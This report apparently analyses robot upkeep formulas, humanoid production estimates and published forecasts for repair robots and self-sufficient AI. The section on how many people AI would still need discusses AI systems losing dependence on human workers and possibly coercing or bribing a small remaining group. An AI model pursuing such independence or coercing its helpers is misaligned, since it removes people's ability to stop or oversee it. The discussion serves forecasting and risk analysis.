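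Replacing a broken limb would be easier for a robot than repairing it. The limb is heavy, but it attaches at a known point, whereas a worn finger gear may be behind several tiny screws. The site could then send the broken limb to a workshop, as with server trays. Even if the site had no staff, people could run the workshop elsewhere, but self-sufficient AI would need robots that could do the fine repair work too.

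### A simple upkeep formula

How much of their time would robots spend repairing each other? Suppose a person needs *h* hours to repair a broken robot, and another robot takes *k* times as long. If each robot breaks down after *m* working hours on average, then

share of the fleet's working time spent on repairs = k × h / m.

If a repair takes a person four hours and a robot five times as long, each breakdown uses 20 hours of another robot's time. A robot that runs 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week works 140 hours between breakdowns, so roughly one working robot in seven (20/140, or about 14%) would be repairing another at any moment.

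| Example | Share of working time |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 14% |
| A breakdown every 30 days | 3% |
| Robots 20 times slower than people | 57% |
| A breakdown every day | 100% |
| Weekly breakdowns, each fixed by a five-minute limb swap | 0.3% |

If repairing each other took 100% of the robots' working time, they would have none left for other work, and if repairs needed more time than that, broken robots would pile up. Even fairly slow and unreliable robots could keep a fleet going if they could do every repair. Making robots break down less often helps as much as making them faster at repairs, and may be easier.

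The formula doesn't include spare parts, so a fleet could have plenty of time for repairs and still stop because it had run out of replacement fingers. The formula also assumes that every repair works. If only 83% did, as in Microsoft's transceiver trials, and the robots retried the failures, the share would rise from 14% to about 17%. Repairs that broke something else would raise it further. If the four hours cover only the handwork, adding two hours to find the fault would raise the share from 14% to 21%, although software could do some of that work without occupying another robot.

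A broken robot also can't work while it waits to be fixed. In the first example, each robot works for 140 hours, spends 20 of them repairing other robots, and then sits idle for 20 more while it is repaired. That leaves 120 useful hours out of 160, or 75%.

At a small site with only two of these robots, the second may break down while repairing the first, leaving neither able to fix the other. If each robot broke down at random once a week on average, this would happen after about a month. If each broke down once every 30 days, it would happen after about 16 months. More robots would make this much less likely, unless a bad software update or a shared design fault stopped them all at once.

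### How fast companies could build robots

Wear also determines how many new robots a growing fleet needs. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't think this trend is reliable, because very few robots were being made and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

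They used two methods to estimate how many robots could be produced if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand surged.

The first was to look at past emergencies. When the Second World War began, for example, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. In the cases they consider most comparable, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They assume humanoid production will reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and double every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. A surge would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth gives roughly 9 to 33 million robots a year, close to their range of 10 to 30 million.

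The second was to find which component would run out first, by dividing the world's output of each component by the number in one robot. Cameras and batteries are plentiful. The tightest limit comes from precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, another type, give the same limit. This is about 30 times the 2025 humanoid output, but it assumes that every reducer goes to humanoids.

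Building more factories can increase the supply of reducers, which are easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms or extreme precision. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum even without a surge. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Construction would therefore take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

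| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer production expands aggressively |
| Over 15 million | Would need unusually good luck, and probably simple hands |

All of these figures depend on the surge. If robots became that useful in 2032 instead, the dates would probably be later too, although companies would start with more factories. According to Park, the market researcher TrendForce forecasts sales of more than two million humanoids in 2030, a figure within the lowest range in the table.

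Dexterous hands would lower these totals because the robot in the estimate doesn't have them. Denain and Rivière write that Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joint drives) in each hand, and that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. Instrumental gives 25 per hand, so 50 may be the figure for a pair. Even with 25 per hand, if each hand actuator needed a small strain wave gear, a compact reducer that suits wrists and fingers, a humanoid would use about 62 of these gears instead of 12. Current output of 12 million gears a year would then supply only about 190,000 robots.

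The production estimate doesn't include replacements for hands that wear out. Yang cites a forecast from the research firm GGII that annual sales of dexterous hands in China will grow from about 19,200 in 2025 to more than 430,000 in 2030. At two per robot, that is enough for 215,000 new humanoids. But if hands last three months, each robot uses eight a year, and 430,000 hands would keep only about 54,000 robots working, with none left for new robots. Sales could grow faster if demand surged, and many robots could use grippers instead. Still, making hands last longer may increase the number of working robots as much as building more factories would.

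Tesla's experience suggests that hands already slow production. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by September 2026, but that the hands were breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that output had grown roughly tenfold in recent months. Even 300 a week would be almost 16,000 a year, about as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. Tesla has installed most of a production line meant to make a million a year, but Musk said reaching that rate would take at least another year.

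Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run everything. Capable robots could speed up production by helping to build factories and other robots, but only after companies had made many such robots.

Repairing data centers would take far fewer robots than these estimates allow for. Twenty robots at each of 1,000 large sites would total 20,000, only slightly more than the 2025 output. Production speed matters much more for self-sufficient AI, which Cotra thinks would need millions of bodies.

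### How many people AI would still need

Those millions of robots might still depend on people for some jobs. In their debate, Cotra suggested the number of people needed might fall from perhaps tens of millions today to thousands, while Lee thought the remaining jobs were too spread out for that.

The number of people needed for robot upkeep alone could vary widely. Suppose a million robots each break down once a week, and people do all the repairs at four hours each. Each robot would need about 209 hours of work per year, and the whole fleet would require roughly 104,000 full-time technicians. If robots did 99% of the repairs, about 1,000 technicians would be enough. If the robots also broke down only once every 30 days, the number would fall to about 240. Lee's objection still applies, since those 240 people couldn't reach every site.

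Cotra also asked about people who do unskilled work while wearing cameras and earpieces, with AI telling them what to do. This would remove the need for rare expertise before robots had good hands. Cotra and Lee agree that this could become possible well before full self-sufficiency, and Lee puts it a decade or more earlier. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. He also said that if AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could manage with humanoids that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them, so his doubts about reliability depend partly on how many robots AI would need.

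The number of people still needed may matter more than the date it reaches zero, because people could lose most of their leverage long before then. If AI systems depend on 30 million people, those people can stop them by refusing to work, and nobody could secretly coerce or bribe so many. But a thousand people could fit in one guarded compound. If the number halved every year from 30 million, it would fall to 1,000 after about 15 years and to one after about 25. Someone watching for the final date would notice the danger about ten years late.

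A small number of helpers could still have a lot of leverage. A thousand engineers who alone know how to fix a chip factory could do more by refusing to work than a thousand people following instructions through an earpiece, who would be easier to replace. The helpers would also need food, medicine and heating, and unless machines or stockpiles supplied these, the AI systems would depend on many more people than those doing the repairs.

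Cotra would like researchers to track how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. Lee would watch humanoids. If companies build many specialized robots but few humanoids, he expects people to keep repairing those robots and carrying parts between them. If humanoids instead take over a growing share of jobs, he thinks they could be doing all jobs after a decade or so.

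## What published forecasts predict

Cotra and Lee have both given dates for self-sufficient AI, but nobody seems to have published a date for robots that can keep a data center or spacecraft running with no people present. Data Center Frontier's four-phase forecast comes closest. Other forecasters have given dates for simpler or broader tasks. These can serve as proxies, though each leaves something out:

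- **Building a PC** involves small connectors and screws. But the parts are new, there is plenty of room, and the robot doesn't have to find a fault or avoid live cables.
- **Wiring a new home** means threading cable through places that are hard to see, much like replacing a fiber. Houses vary more than one company's data halls do, however.
- **Building with LEGO** requires accurate insertion, but the bricks have no cables attached and a mistake does no damage.
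- **Running a household** means months of varied work, but it leaves more room for error, and the owner is usually around to help.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, has led several surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which questioned people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied, 21% of those invited. Each task went to a random subset of respondents, so only about 30 people considered each physical task. The table gives the time until the combined forecast reached a 50% chance that AI could do each task.

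| Task | Respondents | Wait | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 30 | 5.6 years | Early 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions, without specialized robot hardware | 35 | 8.4 years | Late 2024 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 28 | 11.8 years | Early 2028 |

The respondents expected AI to outperform surgeons by 2053. The median estimate was 31 years among those who had studied in Asia and 41 years among those who had studied in North America.

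Individual researchers disagreed widely in a smaller 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). When 17 respondents estimated the chance that a robot could assemble LEGO by 2029, the median was 60%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 95%, and the full range was 5% to 99%. The median was 80% for folding laundry and 90% for assembling IKEA furniture.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the much larger 2023 round, which received answers from 2,778 researchers and around 250 estimates for each task. The survey told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home by about 2040, 17 years after the survey, and to fold laundry within ten years.

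The researchers expected six tasks to be more than ten years away, and wiring a house was the only physical one. They expected the longest wait, 27 years, for solving famous open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The researchers had expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved such a problem, so their judgment of which tasks are hardest deserves little trust.

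Most of the respondents weren't roboticists either. That may not matter much, because Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper cites another survey in which roboticists gave a median of 2065 for human-level AI and other AI experts gave 2061. But that question covered all kinds of work, so the two groups might still disagree about robot dexterity.

### Estimates on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. In late 2025, 53 forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, according to the related questions on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). The middle half of the combined forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038. Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) lists a different reading from late 2025, April 2032.

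Metaculus users have since become more optimistic about at least one related question. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45 to 50% in late 2025. The household date may therefore have moved earlier too.

The LEGO question is about when a machine will match a kindergartner at LEGO construction. In late 2025, the median forecast from 219 forecasters was March 30, 2027. That is probably too early, because the 25th percentile was April 2025, so more than a quarter of the combined forecast was on dates that had already passed with no known success. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions for a long time. If we remove the part of the forecast on past dates and spread the rest evenly between the published points, the median moves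 to around the end of 2028.

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, alongside their estimates of robot production. Metaculus lists ten questions in the series, which seem to include the two most relevant to repair:

- **Building a personal computer.** In June 2026, 19 forecasters expected commercially available robots to do this on their own by August 13, 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. The page lists millimeter-scale work with several components at once as a reason for delay, and standardized parts as a reason it could come sooner.
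- **Building a small house.** In December 2026, 16 forecasters on Metaculus expected general-purpose robots to do this on their own by August 2032.

The PC question is the best proxy for repairing a server. Its estimated date is only four years away, although no robot in Epoch AI's survey had attempted even the full cabling job. The question has so few forecasters that one or two new predictions could move the estimate noticeably.

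The house estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey, which gave about 2040 for the wiring alone. Robotics has improved since 2023, and different people answered. A very simple house might also be enough to meet the definition.

Forecasters expected a much later date for the public sale of a robot that could safely change a baby's diaper. In late 2025, the median forecast among 18 people was July 2041, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2033 to September 2061. The household question is only about when somebody will develop the robot, so part of the nine-year difference may be the time needed to make it safe and sell it. A robot working among live fibers also has to avoid doing damage, although dropping a network link is much less serious than injuring a baby.

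On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030 stood at 49% in December 2025. The Metaculus forecast implied about 30% by the same deadline.

### How earlier dates have fared

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, checked the first survey's 32 tasks in February 2023. AI had achieved ten of them, and the researchers had expected about nine. Levermore gave the researchers' forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the task was achieved, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

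Levermore also tried stretching and shrinking all the forecasts. The researchers' score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. So they weren't consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI as a whole.

The researchers' forecasts were less accurate on robotics. Robots had not yet achieved any of the three physical tasks, and Levermore concluded that robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers predicted. However, only laundry had reached the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of being achieved, so this result was not very surprising.

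The laundry forecast looks worse now. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that within ten years, by mid-2026, it would be feasible for a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a store employee. No robot seems to have done so. Gemini Robotics 2.5 folds a pair of pants in only 40% of attempts, and Epoch AI found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. A 90% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.81. However, the researchers were predicting what a top lab could do if it tried, and the labs may not have tried very hard to match a store employee's speed.

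The 2019 survey's median respondent gave a 50% chance that robots could assemble IKEA furniture by 2024, but in 2026 Epoch AI still placed the task at the early research stage. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 18, 2026 as of December 2024, and it moved about six months later over the following year.

Robots have also beaten expectations. Holson had expected his household challenges to take years rather than months, according to Scientific American, and he has since published a harder set. But a robot could earn each of his medals with one success, whereas the laundry task required it to match a person's quality and speed.

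These cases somewhat support Lee's intuition that physical technology always takes longer than people expect, but there are too few to calculate a reliable correction. The laundry task has already taken almost twice as long as its median forecast. If the PC forecast is off by the same factor, the PC robot would arrive in about spring 2034 instead of August 2030, still within ten years. The true error could be larger, since nobody has met the laundry standard yet.

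### Why dates for general AI don't transfer

Far more people have forecast general AI than repair robots, but many of the general AI forecasts don't cover physical work, so their dates may not apply to repair robots. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

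That question doesn't cover technicians. Robots could learn to swap transceivers long before AI outperforms the best lawyers, or could still struggle with loose cables after it does. The panel's dates are therefore compatible with repair robots arriving early or late.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a much earlier date for a different milestone. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI research happens mostly on computers, so this could happen without any improvement in robots. To get a date for repair robots, we'd have to add the time needed to develop and build them. Adding the four years for testing and factory construction from the earlier invented example would give about 2031.

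In a popular Metaculus question on general AI, the system must be able to control a robot that assembles a model car, according to a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki. In October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters expected the first such system on November 8, 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. That date is within three months of the estimate for the PC-building robot, but the model car is only one of several requirements, and forecasters may be thinking mostly about the others. The estimate is also unstable. In March 2026, it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

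Metaculus users don't seem to expect general AI to take over all physical work quickly. The median estimate from 28 forecasters was that 39.7% of working-age Americans would still have jobs five years after it arrives, compared with roughly 60% now. This isn't a direct forecast of what robots will be able to do, because some people could keep jobs that machines can do. Still, these forecasters probably wouldn't treat November 2030 as the date when machines replace technicians.

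### The forecasts side by side

The estimates below are dates with a 50% chance unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Mid-2016 | A lab could build a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | Early 2022 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Mid-2016 | A lab could build a robot that assembles any LEGO set | Late 2024 |
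| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | A machine matches a kindergartner at LEGO | March 2027 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* respondents | 2019 | Robots can assemble IKEA furniture | 90% chance by 2029 |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Somebody develops a reliable, general household robot | 49% chance before 2030 |
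| Levine | September 2025 | A robot can run a household entirely on its own | 2030 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Commercially available robots can build a PC on their own | August 2030 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system, including assembly of a model car | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | Somebody develops a reliable, general household robot | August 2032 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 |
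| Brooks | September 2025 | First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | After September 2035 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 at the earliest, and he hopes by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Fall 2023 | A lab could build a machine that wires a new home | About 2040 |
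| Metaculus | Late 2025 | The public can buy a robot that safely changes a diaper | July 2041 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Fall 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) |
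| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076, with less than a 10% chance by 2046 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Fall 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Averaging these dates would make little sense, because they refer to different events.

### Different definitions and real disagreements

Small changes in wording can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ by 69 years, but they mention that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" and not when they hear "task."

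Doubts about robots may explain only part of the 69-year gap. When the researchers asked people to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, computer and mathematical jobs came up most often, with 91 answers. None of the five most common categories was repair or construction.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median answer of 17 years. Others were asked how likely it was by specific years, and their answers implied 34 years.

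Forecasters also differ on when a robot counts as able to do a job. Grace and colleagues asked what a top lab could do within a year, the PC question is about robots that people can buy, and Brooks's standard is profitability. These milestones can be years apart. Brooks points out that even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and 15 years later, when commercial versions were on sale, it still wasn't dominant.

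Some apparent conflicts come from these differences. Levine and Brooks, for example, could both be right if Levine's household robot has wheels and simple grippers, or if it works but loses money.

Cotra's and Brooks's forecasts are harder to reconcile, even though they name different milestones. If robots made AI self-sufficient by early 2036, companies would almost certainly have found profitable uses for dexterous robots several years earlier. Brooks could then be right only if those robots weren't humanoids. Cotra could also be right without good robots if AI used tiny biological machines to become self-sufficient, but that isn't her main argument.

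Cotra and Lee define self-sufficient AI the same way, so their different dates reflect a real disagreement. They disagree less about software than those dates suggest. In their debate, Cotra recalled Lee writing on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee doubted that it would have enough physical bodies to use them.

Much of the 40-year difference between their forecasts is therefore about making millions of robots that are cheap, durable and easy to repair. That matters much less for a data center, so the difference may not apply to the date of the first unattended site.
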